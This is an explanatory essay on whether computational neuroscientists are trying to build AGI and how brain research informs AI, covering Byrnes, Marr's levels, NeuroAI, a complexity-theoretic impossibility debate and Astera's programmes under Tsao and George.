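# Are Computational Neuroscientists Trying to Build AGI, and How Much Does Brain Research Feed into AI?

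## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Computational neuroscience uses mathematical models and simulation to study what nervous systems compute and how. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can solve problems and complete tasks across the same range as people. Whether such a system exists yet depends on whose definition you use. The two subjects have overlapped since the 1940s, but people disagree about how significant the overlap is now, and in particular about whether brain research could produce a machine that is intelligent for the same reasons people are.

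*What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (Steven Byrnes, 2022) lists seven popular opinions about brain-like AGI, including "Neuroscientists aren't trying to invent AGI, so we shouldn't expect them to succeed."

Byrnes's own answer, in the July 2024 revision, begins "There's some truth to this, but I mostly disagree" and makes three claims. First, some leading computational neuroscientists are explicitly trying to invent AGI. He names Randall O'Reilly, Jeff Hawkins, and Dileep George and other neuroscientists at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Second, AI researchers, some of them leading figures, make an effort to follow new work in neuroscience and use its ideas. Third, anyone who works out a brain algorithm that matters for AGI has done part of the work of inventing brain-like AGI, whether or not they meant to. Byrnes revised the post again in June 2026. He left the wording of the objection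 unchanged, and the changelog lists the reply among the edited passages but doesn't describe the edit.

Byrnes is a physicist by training and a research fellow at the Astera Institute. The foundation now funds its own brain-inspired AGI effort, which George has led since February 2026, so Byrnes has a tie to one of the efforts that would support his claim. But he hardly promotes these efforts. In the June 2026 revision, he calls brain-like AGI a threat model, compares his work to earthquake safety, and expects that such a system would probably kill everyone.

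The objection assumes that neuroscientists aren't trying to build AGI and infers that they won't achieve it. Byrnes denies the premise by naming people who are trying, and he denies the inference by saying that understanding counts whatever the intent. He connects these replies by mentioning AI researchers who read neuroscience, since they could use findings from neuroscientists who aren't trying to build AGI. He needs this connection because he expects, elsewhere in the same post, that "AGI will be created by people trying to create AGI".

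### The terms

Byrnes defines AGI as an algorithm that can figure things out, understand what is going on and get things done, using language, science and technology, roughly as most adult humans can. He says toddlers, chimpanzees and today's large language models cannot do this. His example of something AI still cannot do is plan a company, found it and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without any human help.

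Others use a different standard for AGI, or don't state one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) observes that executives, researchers and politicians all talk about AGI without seeming to agree on what it is. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Four academics argued in a *Nature* commentary, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises, that today's systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines AGI more narrowly, as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual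 tasks one can do with a computer, and says Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets that standard.

The same essay includes a test that happens to resemble Byrnes's. Its author told the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his attention a month. The model screened 22 ideas, settled on a service for equipment sales representatives, read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments and produced the first issues. The target is far below a billion dollars, but the task is of the same kind. Two readers could agree on all the facts of this test and still disagree about whether the model counts as AGI.

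Whether researchers use the term "AGI" is a poor guide to whether they are trying to build it. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI exists to build AGI, called it "not a super useful term" in 2025, according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*. Neuroscientists may also avoid the term while hoping to build AGI, or use it in a grant application when their goal is more modest.

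*Brain-like AGI* is a narrower term. Byrnes uses it for AGI whose code has algorithmic ingredients similar to those that give humans general intelligence, and which can do what humans do for the same underlying reasons. Programmers could take those ingredients from the brain or reinvent them. The machine doesn't have to copy the whole brain. Some people born without a cerebellum hold down jobs and live independently, so he concludes that an AGI could probably do without one too. He also doesn't require simulated spiking neurons or consciousness. He gives "actor-critic model-based" reinforcement learning as an example of an existing family of methods that comes fairly close. In such a system, one part chooses actions, another estimates how well things are going, and both use a learned model of how the world behaves.

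Byrnes explicitly distinguishes brain-like AGI from *whole brain emulation*, which is a detailed simulation of one particular brain. Emulating a retired schoolteacher's brain would require a map of the connections between her neurons (a *connectome*) and much else, and a successful emulation would remember her pupils. A brain-like AGI would start without anyone's memories but would acquire them the way the brain does.

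That contrast depends on the difference between a *learning algorithm*, the rule by which a system changes with experience, and a *trained model*, which is the result. A child who grows up in Helsinki learns Finnish, and one who grows up in Nairobi may learn Swahili. The same learning rules are presumably at work in both, but the contents of their brains end up very different. Byrnes expects the same division in a brain-like AGI, where people write the code, including the learning rules, and those rules then build a huge model from experience, perhaps with trillions of adjustable parameters.

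Someone building AGI may need to understand much less about the brain than a neuroscientist does. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes argues that brains probably do some useful things in ways that are, for all practical purposes, inscrutable. As one reason, he cites Adrian Thompson's work in the 1990s, which used an evolutionary process to design circuits on a reprogrammable chip. The circuits worked, but it was very hard to explain how. A builder can try leaving out such mechanisms, which a neuroscientist would have to explain.

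Much of the daily practice of *computational neuroscience* has little to do with building machines. Suppose a monkey has to judge whether a cloud of flickering dots is drifting left or right. A computational neuroscientist might model the decision as a running total of noisy evidence, which triggers a response when it reaches a threshold. They would then check whether the model predicts the monkey's speed and mistakes, and whether the firing of certain neurons climbs as the running total does. Neuroscience borrowed this idea of accumulating evidence from the mathematics of statistical decision theory.

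*NeuroAI* is research that uses AI to study the brain or neuroscience to improve AI. It includes comparing the inner activity of an image-recognition network with recordings from the visual cortex to learn about the brain, and adding a memory system modelled on the hippocampus to a software agent to improve the agent. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Middlebrooks (2024) that this exchange is a "virtuous circle" that drives progress in both fields. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) reports a similar view among computational neuroscientists, that brains and artificial networks have diverged but there is still much to learn from comparing them.

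### Marr's three levels

A system can resemble the brain in some respects and not in others, so anyone who calls it "brain-like" needs to say which respects matter. The usual way to do this comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982. Marr held that you can describe any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that run the algorithm.

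Take the task of telling where a sound comes from. At the level of the problem (Marr called this the computational level), the relevant fact is that a sound from the right reaches the right ear first. If the ears are a distance *d* apart, sound travels at speed *c*, and a distant source lies at an angle θ from straight ahead, the lag between the ears is roughly

Δt = (d × sin θ) / c

If a listener's ears are 20 centimetres apart and a sound comes from 30 degrees to one side, it reaches the far ear about 0.3 milliseconds after the near one. The problem is to work out the angle from this lag.

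At the level of the algorithm, one method is to delay the signal from each ear by a range of amounts, compare the delayed copies, and find the pair that matches best. The delay that produced the match gives the lag, which gives the angle.

At the level of physical implementation, a barn owl does this in its brainstem. Nerve fibres of varying length supply the delays, and certain neurons fire most strongly when signals from the two ears arrive together. A conference-room microphone can run much the same algorithm on a chip, using stored numbers instead of nerve fibres. Small mammals such as gerbils seem to solve the same problem with a different algorithm, which compares the overall activity of two large groups of neurons, one on each side of the brain.

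In Byrnes's sense, the microphone is owl-like, while a gerbil is at most slightly so. He cares about resemblance in the algorithm, and writes that it is fine if the resemblance exists only at a higher level of abstraction than neurons and dendrites. Much of neuroscience concerns ion channels, cell types and wiring, which belong to the physical level. Such work bears on brain-like AGI to the extent that somebody can infer an algorithm from it, and even an excellent result about a synapse may not make the algorithm any clearer.

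### Four things that "feeds into AI" can mean

Suppose an engineer reads about the owl's delay lines and builds a device with delay lines. This is *direct transfer*, in which an engineer uses a mechanism learned from a finding about the brain. Such a claim can be checked, because it requires that the finding came before the device, that the engineer knew of it, and that the mechanism in the device matches the one in the animal.

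If the engineer notices that animals have two ears, puts two microphones on a robot and takes the method from a signal-processing textbook, the brain has provided only *loose inspiration*, meaning that it suggested a direction but not a mechanism. Real inventions often mix the two. Byrnes's comparison is with the Wright brothers, who drew extensively on large soaring birds but left out the flapping and used propellers, which airships already had.

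*Convergence* is when engineers devise the delay-and-compare method on their own and physiologists independently find evidence of it in the owl. Neuroscience then contributed nothing to the invention, however close the match. Convergence needs particular care here because, under Byrnes's definition, a reinvented algorithm is as brain-like as a copied one. A series of convergent discoveries would therefore bring brain-like AGI closer without supporting the idea that brain research feeds into AI.

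Finally, brain research can influence AI through *the movement of people*. According to McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, George helped develop a theory of how the neocortex learns while at the company Numenta, then worked on vision and robotics at Vicarious and on agents at Google DeepMind before joining Astera. A researcher with that history brings along questions and a sense of which ideas are worth trying. This influence may be large, but it is hard to trace, and a career in both fields does not show that the researcher carried any particular mechanism from one to the other.

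A shared vocabulary shows even less. The *transformer*, the neural network design behind most large language models, relies on a mechanism called attention, which assigns a strength to the relationship between every pair of words in a passage. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* explains that this is not what most cognitive neuroscientists mean by attention. Zador, who champions NeuroAI, told Middlebrooks that transformers are "almost a counter-example" to its successes, because they bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain.

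### What evidence would settle it

Taken literally, the claim that some neuroscientists are trying to build AGI needs only one or two true cases, and a plain statement of purpose from a working brain researcher would be nearly enough to establish it. But such statements are easy to make, so staff, budgets and running code should count for more. The claim would fail if the people Byrnes names wanted something narrower, such as a better robot or a theory of the cortex, or if they were not really neuroscientists. George, for example, could reasonably be classed as a neuroscientist or an AI researcher. He took his doctorate under Bernard Widrow, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, and co-founded two companies, but he has also published detailed models of cortical circuits. Even several clear cases would not answer the milder objection that nearly everyone else in the field is working on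 other things, which can only be addressed with evidence about the field as a whole.

The claim about AI researchers is that they read neuroscience and use it. Citations, testimony and joint appointments help show whether they read it, but are weak evidence of use, because a paper can cite a brain study in its first paragraph and never rely on it again. Better evidence of use would be a design decision that someone can trace to a particular finding, followed by an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. Byrnes's claim would be doubtful if the citations proved rare or incidental to the work, or if removing the borrowed parts made no difference.

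Byrnes's claim about intent is partly a matter of definition. Building a machine by reverse-engineering the brain requires the brain's algorithm, so whoever works out that algorithm has done part of the job, whether or not they meant to. The open question is how often this happens in practice. Cases where engineers used a result from someone who wasn't thinking about machines would support Byrnes. It would count against him if engineers usually had the algorithm first, or if published accounts of brain algorithms tended to go unused for decades.

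## What do most computational neuroscientists say they are trying to do?

Computational neuroscientists who state a purpose for their field usually say it is to explain the brain. *Computational Neuroscience* (Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland, 1988) gives the "ultimate aim" as explaining how the brain uses electrical and chemical signals to represent and process information. *What Is Computational Neuroscience?* (Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski, 1988), a chapter from the same year, describes the aim as using the concepts and technology of computing to help explain how neural structures achieve their effects.

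The *Computational Neuroscience* article uses a slide rule to draw a distinction much like the one between Marr's levels. A mechanical explanation would describe lining up certain marks, moving the slider and reading off a number. A computational explanation would add that the marks are spaced logarithmically. Since log(a × b) = log a + log b, adding two lengths multiplies the numbers they represent.

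Sejnowski and colleagues also called discovering the brain's algorithms one of the field's major research objectives. Byrnes would count some of that work as progress towards brain-like AGI. But Sejnowski and colleagues didn't expect to find one general-purpose algorithm. They thought the brain was probably a collection of special-purpose systems, each efficient at its own task but limited in flexibility.

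They were also interested in machines. They described the engineer Carver Mead's "retina" chip, which used a 48-by-48 grid of light sensors to compute how an image varied across space and time. They thought such chips might lead to a new computing technology, but the use they described in most detail was running brain simulations faster. Five years later, in *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience*, Sejnowski and Churchland (1993) called brains far more powerful, flexible and compact than any manufactured computer.

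### Explaining, treating and building

James DiCarlo's vision research at MIT, for example, aims to explain the brain. He described it at a March 2024 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024). Anatomists had spent decades mapping the connections between visual areas in the monkey brain, but the maps didn't explain how those areas processed an image. Around 2013, DiCarlo's group built models with many unknown parameters and used AI engineering tools to set those parameters so that the models could recognise objects. This eventually led to models whose activity matched that of the brain's object-recognition pathway. DiCarlo considers them the best current hypotheses about how that pathway works.

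Viktor Jirsa, who leads the Virtual Brain Twin Project, wants to treat disease. When epilepsy doesn't respond to treatment, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes to find out where the seizures start, but the electrodes reach only part of the brain. Jirsa's team combines a patient's data into a simulation of their brain, a "digital twin", which could help predict where seizures start in areas the electrodes don't reach. The twin doesn't need to be intelligent, and this work is closer to whole brain emulation than to brain-like AGI.

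The clearest programme for building machines is NeuroAI, at least as Anthony Zador and his co-authors describe it below. A single project can combine several aims. For example, DiCarlo speculated at the same workshop that his vision models might one day guide treatments for anxiety and mood disorders.

### The NeuroAI proposal

In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) argue that understanding how brains compute will reveal basic ingredients of intelligence and lead to the next revolution in AI. They call for a generation of researchers trained in both neuroscience and engineering, who could judge which details of the brain matter for AI. They also want more support for theoretical and experimental research on neural computation, and a shared computing platform for developing and testing simulated animals. They compare this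 platform to a particle accelerator or a large telescope. They would like governments to set the overall direction of this work, possibly through a new agency.

Their central proposal is the *embodied Turing test*. In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a judge holds a written conversation with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the real animal. The test depends on the species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel jump through trees.

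They suggest working up through the animals that neuroscientists already study, from worms and flies to fish, rodents and primates. For a rodent, researchers would start by simulating a body with realistic bones, muscles and tendons in a virtual world with realistic physics. They would then design a controller, guided by recordings of brain activity and maps of neural connections, and compare the simulated animal's behaviour with detailed video records of real rodents. Standard versions of these challenges would let different groups measure their progress and compete. According to the 2023 proposal, no AI system was then close to passing.

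This immediate target is much narrower than AGI, since even a perfect artificial beaver couldn't hold a conversation. But Zador and colleagues expect that matching the perception and movement of animals would be "the bulk of the work in developing general AI", leaving a considerably smaller step to human-level intelligence. They reason that the skills animals use to deal with the physical world evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent and depends on those skills. They say the programme will eventually lead to artificial agents that match human capabilities, which would be AGI by most definitions.

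Whether the proposal leads to AGI therefore depends on that argument about evolution. Large language models are evidence against one version of it. The model in One Useful Thing's business test launched a service without first matching any animal's motor skills, so machines don't have to acquire abilities in the order they evolved. The proposal's authors could reply that such models still lack a robust understanding of the physical world. They made a similar criticism of the language models of 2022.

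Zador wrote the first draft, and three of his 26 co-authors edited it extensively. Most of the signatories work at universities or research institutes. The five who listed a company were Matthew Botvinick and Timothy Lillicrap at Google DeepMind, Yann LeCun and David Sussillo at Meta, and Jeff Hawkins at Numenta. DiCarlo signed, as did Sejnowski, 35 years after he helped to define the field's aim as explanation. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio also signed, though both are better known for AI than for neuroscience. The paper grew out of discussions after a 2020 conference called From Neuroscience to Artificially Intelligent Systems, where many of the signatories had been invited speakers. This group was already interested in connecting the two fields, so their views can't be taken to represent those of neuroscientists in general.

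The preprint *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) says that NeuroAI research exists "largely at the margins of mainstream neuroscience". It adds that the main reasons for training neuroscientists, and for funding that training, have been to improve human health and to understand the brain for its own sake. Zador and his coauthors would have had little need to write the paper if most of their colleagues were already trying to build AI.

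### What researchers say when asked

Cosyne is an annual conference on computational and systems neuroscience that Zador and Alexandre Pouget co-founded. At the 2024 meeting in Lisbon, Paul Middlebrooks moderated a discussion among six researchers, which he released as Brain Inspired's *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel* (2024). An audience member who was interested in neuroscience partly as a way to help people with disabilities and mental illness asked the panellists why they were interested in AI.

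Zador paraphrased the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that we don't understand what we cannot build. He said he could tell any story he liked about how a circuit works, but he wouldn't know whether it was true until he tried to build it. Eva Dyer, who came to neuroscience from machine learning, saw a chance to use its tools to learn about disease and brain function. Kim Stachenfeld of DeepMind said that AI gave neuroscience a useful frame of reference and that intelligence had struck her as an especially fundamental problem. Jonathan Pillow, who said he didn't work on NeuroAI, was interested in information processing in general, including how a brain or an artificial system keeps track of things over long periods. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google hoped to find general principles that would explain real brains and let engineers build things like them.

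Nobody gave AGI as their reason. Only Agüera y Arcas described building machines as a goal in itself, although Zador had mentioned that in his doctoral research he looked for features of biological networks that artificial ones lacked. Six people are a tiny sample, but a panel about NeuroAI should attract people who want to build AI from neuroscience, so it is telling that most of them gave other reasons.

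AGI did come up when they discussed whether AI still needs neuroscience. Zador described three possibilities. Scaling up current methods might be enough to reach AGI, in which case AI researchers have no reason to study the brain. Something might be missing that engineers will find on their own. Or progress might stall until engineers look at how brains solve the problem. Zador is betting on the third. Pouget was much more doubtful. He said it would be hard to name a modern idea from neuroscience that was influencing AI, and asked whether a funder with $100 million would do better to pay AI researchers to work on neuroscience.

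Stachenfeld described a similar change at DeepMind. She said its neuroscience team originally set out to understand the brain in order to build AI, but that neuroscience work there had shrunk a lot. Some of the team had moved to machine learning, and others, including her, were using AI to study the brain. She also said neuroscientists don't need AI to justify their work, because understanding the brain is "its own imperative".

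Speakers at the National Academies workshop disagreed about how far neuroscience and AI share a goal. DiCarlo called their goals nearly identical and described AI's as building machines, and accompanying theories, that explain the mechanisms of human abilities. But he said later in the session that engineers mainly want a system to produce the right output, while neuroscientists also need it to match the brain at several levels of detail.

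Ankit Patel, who works in both neuroscience and engineering, said that building powerful AI no longer requires insights from neuroscience experiments. He urged neuroscientists to concentrate on knowledge with clinical uses, such as deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression. The National Academies present these views as the speakers' own, not as a consensus. A survey of a random sample of computational neuroscientists about their aims would be better evidence than either meeting.

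### The view that AI should be a tool for theory

Some researchers who study the mind computationally think building a human-like machine is the wrong goal. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) defends an older idea of AI as a source of concepts, models, proofs and simulations for developing theories of cognition. In a talk reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, Iris van Rooij called the attempt to build models that mimic human intelligence "Makeism". She would prefer researchers to treat a computational model of the mind as a formal hypothesis, which can be useful even if nobody turns it into a working machine.

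Van Rooij and her colleagues also claim to prove that the engineering goal is out of reach. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out their proof and disputes it. The proof imagines an engineer who can sample examples of situations and what people did in them. From these examples, the engineer has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that behaves in a human-like way more often than blind guessing would. For a situation *s*, the requirement is

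Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s is the set that would count as human-like in situation *s*, so |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of blind guessing. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours would count, a guess succeeds 5% of the time. The program has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n), which can be small as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly as the problem size *n* increases.

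Van Rooij and her colleagues argue that this problem is intractable, meaning roughly that the computation it requires grows too fast to be practical. They link it to another problem already known to be intractable. In that problem, you are given a stream of inputs with yes-or-no labels and promised that either a short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to say which is true. If you had an efficient method for learning human-like behaviour, you could run it on this stream and check whether the resulting program beat the coin toss. That would solve the intractable problem efficiently, so no such method can exist.

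Guerzhoy replies that the stream in the second problem can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, whereas human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on a stream scrambled with a cryptographic function. He points out that the same proof would imply that learning to sort images by whether their average brightness is above a threshold is intractable, when it is easy. This seems to be a decisive objection to the proof, although, as Guerzhoy says, it doesn't show that machines can learn to be human-like.

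He adds that a learning system can succeed where a blind search would fail if its built-in assumptions (its *inductive biases*) suit the problem. Brain research could help identify such assumptions. At the National Academies workshop, Patel and the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick both said that a better understanding of the inductive biases humans have evolved would help AI. The proof also concerns a learner that has only examples of human behaviour, whereas neuroscientists can study the brain directly.

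The view of AI as a tool doesn't depend on the proof, however. Zador's answer at Cosyne is a better reply to that view, because it makes building part of the science. He recalled that vision researchers once thought they could explain vision by adding more and more feature detectors, which are cells that respond to simple patterns such as edges. They learned that this was wrong by spending a generation trying to build systems that worked that way. Van Rooij's side can answer that a successful machine doesn't necessarily explain anything. Haas, one of the speakers who closed the workshop session, made the same point when she said that a computer can produce the same output as the brain by a different mechanism. Building a machine can therefore show that a theory is inadequate, but a working machine doesn't show that the brain works the same way.

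### Why grants and manifestos are weak evidence of intent

Neuroscientists have to describe their work in terms that funders will support. Agüera y Arcas complained on the Cosyne panel that people doing basic science on neural networks have to write grants about epilepsy, and people studying cells have to write about Alzheimer's disease. He works at Google and was probably exaggerating, but the incentive is real. In the NeuroAI preprint's funding acknowledgements, Andreas Tolias listed money from the US National Institutes of Health alongside DARPA and IARPA, which fund research for the US military and intelligence agencies. These funders are likely to want different reasons for studying the same circuit.

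Some neuroscientists may also exaggerate their relevance to AI. Patel told the workshop that grant reviewers should be sceptical of proposals claiming that an experiment will advance AI, a warning that makes sense only if researchers write them. Researchers can therefore use a grant application to hide an interest in building AI or to claim one they don't have.

The NeuroAI paper has a similar problem, because it asks for money and its authors work in the field that would receive it. The preprint also lists thirteen authors with ties to for-profit companies, including DeepMind, Meta and several neurotechnology firms. This doesn't mean they are insincere, but people can sign a proposal without agreeing strongly with every part of it. Pouget, for example, signed the paper, and about a year after it appeared he was the panellist at Cosyne who questioned whether funding neuroscience was a good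 way to improve AI. He hadn't necessarily changed his mind, since the paper acknowledges that AI often draws on findings that are decades old.

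## Which brain researchers say they are trying to build AGI?

The Astera Institute in Emeryville, California, is the clearest case by budget and staff. It has promised more than $1.6 billion over ten years to two linked programmes, one to study the brain and one to build AI.

Jed McCaleb, who founded the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar, set up Astera in 2020 with his spouse Seemay Chou, a former biology professor. According to QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a copy of a Forbes article, McCaleb has pledged $1 billion for AGI and another $600 million for neuroscience, which together make up about two-fifths of his fortune of about $3.9 billion. He doesn't have to satisfy grant reviewers, but he isn't a brain researcher himself, so the people he has hired and their plans are what matter here.

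### Doris Tsao's neuroscience programme

Astera's AGI work began with a team called Obelisk. According to *AGI Program*, Astera's 2025 description of the team, Obelisk took "an exploratory, neuroscience-informed approach to engineering AGI". Among other problems, it studied how an agent that is rarely rewarded can tell which of its actions earned the reward. Astera listed its two leaders as McCaleb and Gary Miguel, who had led engineering teams at Microsoft and Google. Obelisk was therefore closer to an AI laboratory with an interest in the brain than to a group of neuroscientists building AI.

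That changed in December 2025, when Astera hired the neuroscientist Doris Tsao to lead a programme of brain experiments. Astera (2025) said finding the principles behind the brain's internal model of the world would help explain conscious experience and provide "a new framework for AGI".

Tsao is known for her work on how monkeys' brains represent faces. You can describe a face with a list of numbers for features such as the width of the jaw and the distance between the eyes. Her experiments suggest that the firing of a face-selective neuron is roughly a weighted sum of such numbers:

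r ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here r is how far the neuron's firing rises above or falls below its usual rate, the f's describe the face, and the weights w differ from neuron to neuron. If you record from enough neurons with different weights, you can solve for the f's and draw the face the monkey was looking at. No single neuron stands for a particular person. The code is geometric, in that each face is a point in a many-dimensional space and each neuron's firing rate measures how far along one direction that point lies.

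A scene usually contains several objects in some arrangement, so a code for single objects isn't enough. Astera is betting that the brain's code is *compositional*, meaning it has basic units and rules for combining them, as a language has words and grammar. A small number of units could then describe many scenes. With 1,000 words for objects and 50 for relations between them, you could describe 50 million scenes as simple as "the cup is on the book". Astera acknowledges that the brain's use of such a code is still a hypothesis.

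To test it, Tsao's group will first record from many neurons while animals see and do a wide range of things. Once they have a proposed code, they will try to write it into the brain by stimulating neurons. For example, if they found one pattern for "food" and another for "on the left", they could produce both in an animal that saw no food and watch whether it went left. This would be a much stronger test than recording alone, because neural activity can accompany a perception without causing it.

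Forbes reported in March 2026 that the researchers planned to fit mice with small brain implants and record their brain activity during simple tasks such as navigating a maze. They hoped to build a library that matched brain states to perceptions and actions, and then turn their findings into code for a new kind of AI. They also planned experiments on monkeys and people.

### How recordings would lead to an AI design

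Astera has described this step only in outline. *Neuro*, its account of the programme as of September 2026, says that principles found in the brain can guide the design of AI *world models*, which are learned models of how an environment behaves. Running those models in varied real-world situations would also test the theories about the brain.

The programme is studying, among other things, how the brain separates what an object is from where it is. Suppose Tsao's group found that the brain uses one set of neurons for identity, another for location, and a temporary link between them. Engineers could build a world model with the same separation and compare it with an otherwise identical model that mixes the two kinds of information. If the separated version learned to follow new objects from fewer examples, that would be a good example of direct transfer. If it lost track of an object that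 rolled behind a sofa, the neuroscientists would have reason to look for something missing from their theory.

But a neural code may not give engineers everything they need. Recordings from an adult mouse show how its brain represents the world after learning. That representation is closer to a trained model than to the learning algorithm engineers would have to write. Knowing the code would let them rule out algorithms that don't produce it, but many different algorithms might produce it.

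It is also unclear how far the neuroscience programme still aims at AGI. By September 2026, Astera described the programme's purpose as "Understanding and engineering consciousness", and hoped it would lead to treatments for blindness, paralysis and psychiatric illness, among other results. In the same account, Astera promises close work with its AI team and calls understanding and engineering intelligence "one endeavor", but doesn't mention AGI by name. Byrnes doesn't require a brain-like AGI to be conscious, so the programme could achieve its stated purpose without bringing one much closer. These descriptions are Astera's, so they are better evidence of what it hired Tsao to do than of her own motives.

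### Dileep George's AGI division

George's motives are much clearer. While at DeepMind, he wrote on his website that his goals were "to understand how the brain works and to build Artificial General Intelligence". His career since he co-founded Numenta fits both goals.

At Numenta he and Jeff Hawkins developed a theory of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, called *Hierarchical Temporal Memory*. It starts from the observation that images close together in time usually have the same cause. When you walk around a chair, the pattern of light on your retina changes constantly, but the chair stays the same. A unit at the bottom of the hierarchy learns to group small patterns that tend to follow one another. It passes its estimate of the most likely cause to the units above, which do the same over larger areas and longer periods and send predictions back down. A system built this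 way could learn to recognise a chair from different angles without anyone labelling the images.

George then co-founded Vicarious, where his team built a vision system that could read text-based CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. McCaleb says the system needed about as few examples as a person does. It treated an object's outline separately from its surface, and when letters overlapped, it used feedback from higher levels to decide which line belonged to which letter. This brain-inspired design produced a real result, but reading distorted letters is a narrow task, and Vicarious's later commercial work was in industrial robots.

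Alphabet, Google's parent company, eventually bought Vicarious. The robotics business went to Intrinsic, another Alphabet company, and the research team joined DeepMind "to accelerate progress toward AGI", as George put it. At DeepMind, he worked on agents that remember and plan, and on how they could learn the underlying structure of their environments.

In February 2026, McCaleb and Chou announced in *Sharpening Astera's focus* that Astera's technical divisions would run much like start-ups, each under a leader with authority similar to a chief executive's. Two days later Astera named George as head of its AGI division. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla came with him from DeepMind to lead research on world models with *hierarchical latent variables*. A latent variable is something a model infers but can't observe directly. If you see a man carrying a suitcase, checking his watch and hailing a taxi,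 you might infer that he is going to the airport. A model that inferred this at a high level of its hierarchy could predict the next hour of his day without first predicting every step.

According to Astera's *Neuro-AI*, the division is looking for "the foundational principles of human-like Artificial General Intelligence". It has kept Obelisk's research questions and added others, including what engineers can discover about learning from little data by studying the structure of the neocortex. It plans to measure progress on tasks where people still do much better than the best AI.

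McCaleb and George bonded over their doubt that scaling up transformers will produce AGI. When he announced George's appointment, McCaleb argued that current systems can't keep to a goal through a long, complex series of actions, learn continuously from experience as people do, or learn from only a few examples. Claude Fable 5.2 launched a business in One Useful Thing's test, which is evidence against at least the strongest form of the first claim. The test wasn't designed to measure continuous learning or how much data the model needed, so Astera's case for studying the brain is stronger on those points. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Forbes that he also expects AGI to need further breakthroughs, but "a lot of medium-sized" ones rather than a single sweeping change.

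George prefers philanthropy to venture capital for this work. He told Forbes that start-ups have to worry about their next funding round and the demonstration needed to secure it, which distracts them from the core research problems. He hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026.

### What Astera publishes

In its 2026 accounts of the two programmes, Astera reports no measured results. This isn't surprising for programmes that had just begun, but it means the evidence so far is about people and money. Obelisk, which is older, also had no obligation to publish.

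Astera plans to share the neuroscience programme's research "exclusively outside traditional journals", hoping to release more useful work faster. It promises to publish data, code and methods as well as results. McCaleb says the AGI division will also follow Astera's commitment to open science, although its researchers don't have to publish.

Astera's safety policy seems to have changed. In 2025 it said it would carefully consider the safety implications before releasing Obelisk's code or results. Its 2026 description of the AI division has no such caveat, and Astera says of its neuroscience programme that everything it does is in the open. McCaleb thinks an AI that works more like a human brain will be easier to understand and therefore safer. Byrnes expects such a system to be extremely dangerous, and if he is right, it matters a great deal whether Astera would withhold a discovery that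 worked.

### Jeff Hawkins and Randall O'Reilly

Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot handheld computer before he co-founded Numenta, has since developed a different theory of the neocortex. The neocortex contains many small vertical columns of neurons that look broadly alike. Hawkins proposes that every column learns models of whole objects by recording which features it finds at which locations on the object. Neuroscientists have traditionally assumed that columns in the early sensory areas detect simple features, which higher areas combine into whole objects.

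If you reach into a bag and touch an object with three fingers, one finger might feel a smooth curve, which could be part of a mug or a bottle. Another might feel a handle, which could be part of a mug or a jug, and the third a wide rim, which could be part of a mug or a bowl. In Hawkins's theory, the columns that receive these sensations share possible matches and converge on the mug, the only object that fits all three. He calls this the Thousand Brains Theory because the brain has thousands of models of the same object instead of one.

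If Hawkins is right, an engineer could build a general learning system by figuring out how one column works, copying it many times, and connecting the copies so they can vote. That would make his theory unusually useful for building AGI. But the theory depends on columns doing much the same thing everywhere, whereas Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland described the brain in 1988 as a collection of special-purpose systems.

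Randall O'Reilly, the other neuroscientist outside DeepMind whom Byrnes names, builds models in which several brain areas work together. In his Leabra framework, connections strengthen between neurons that are active at the same time, and they also adjust to reduce the difference between the network's prediction and what happened. Middlebrooks (2025), in *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*, groups O'Reilly with Chris Eliasmith, who built the brain model Spaun, as creators of *cognitive architectures*, designs for a whole mind made of interacting parts.

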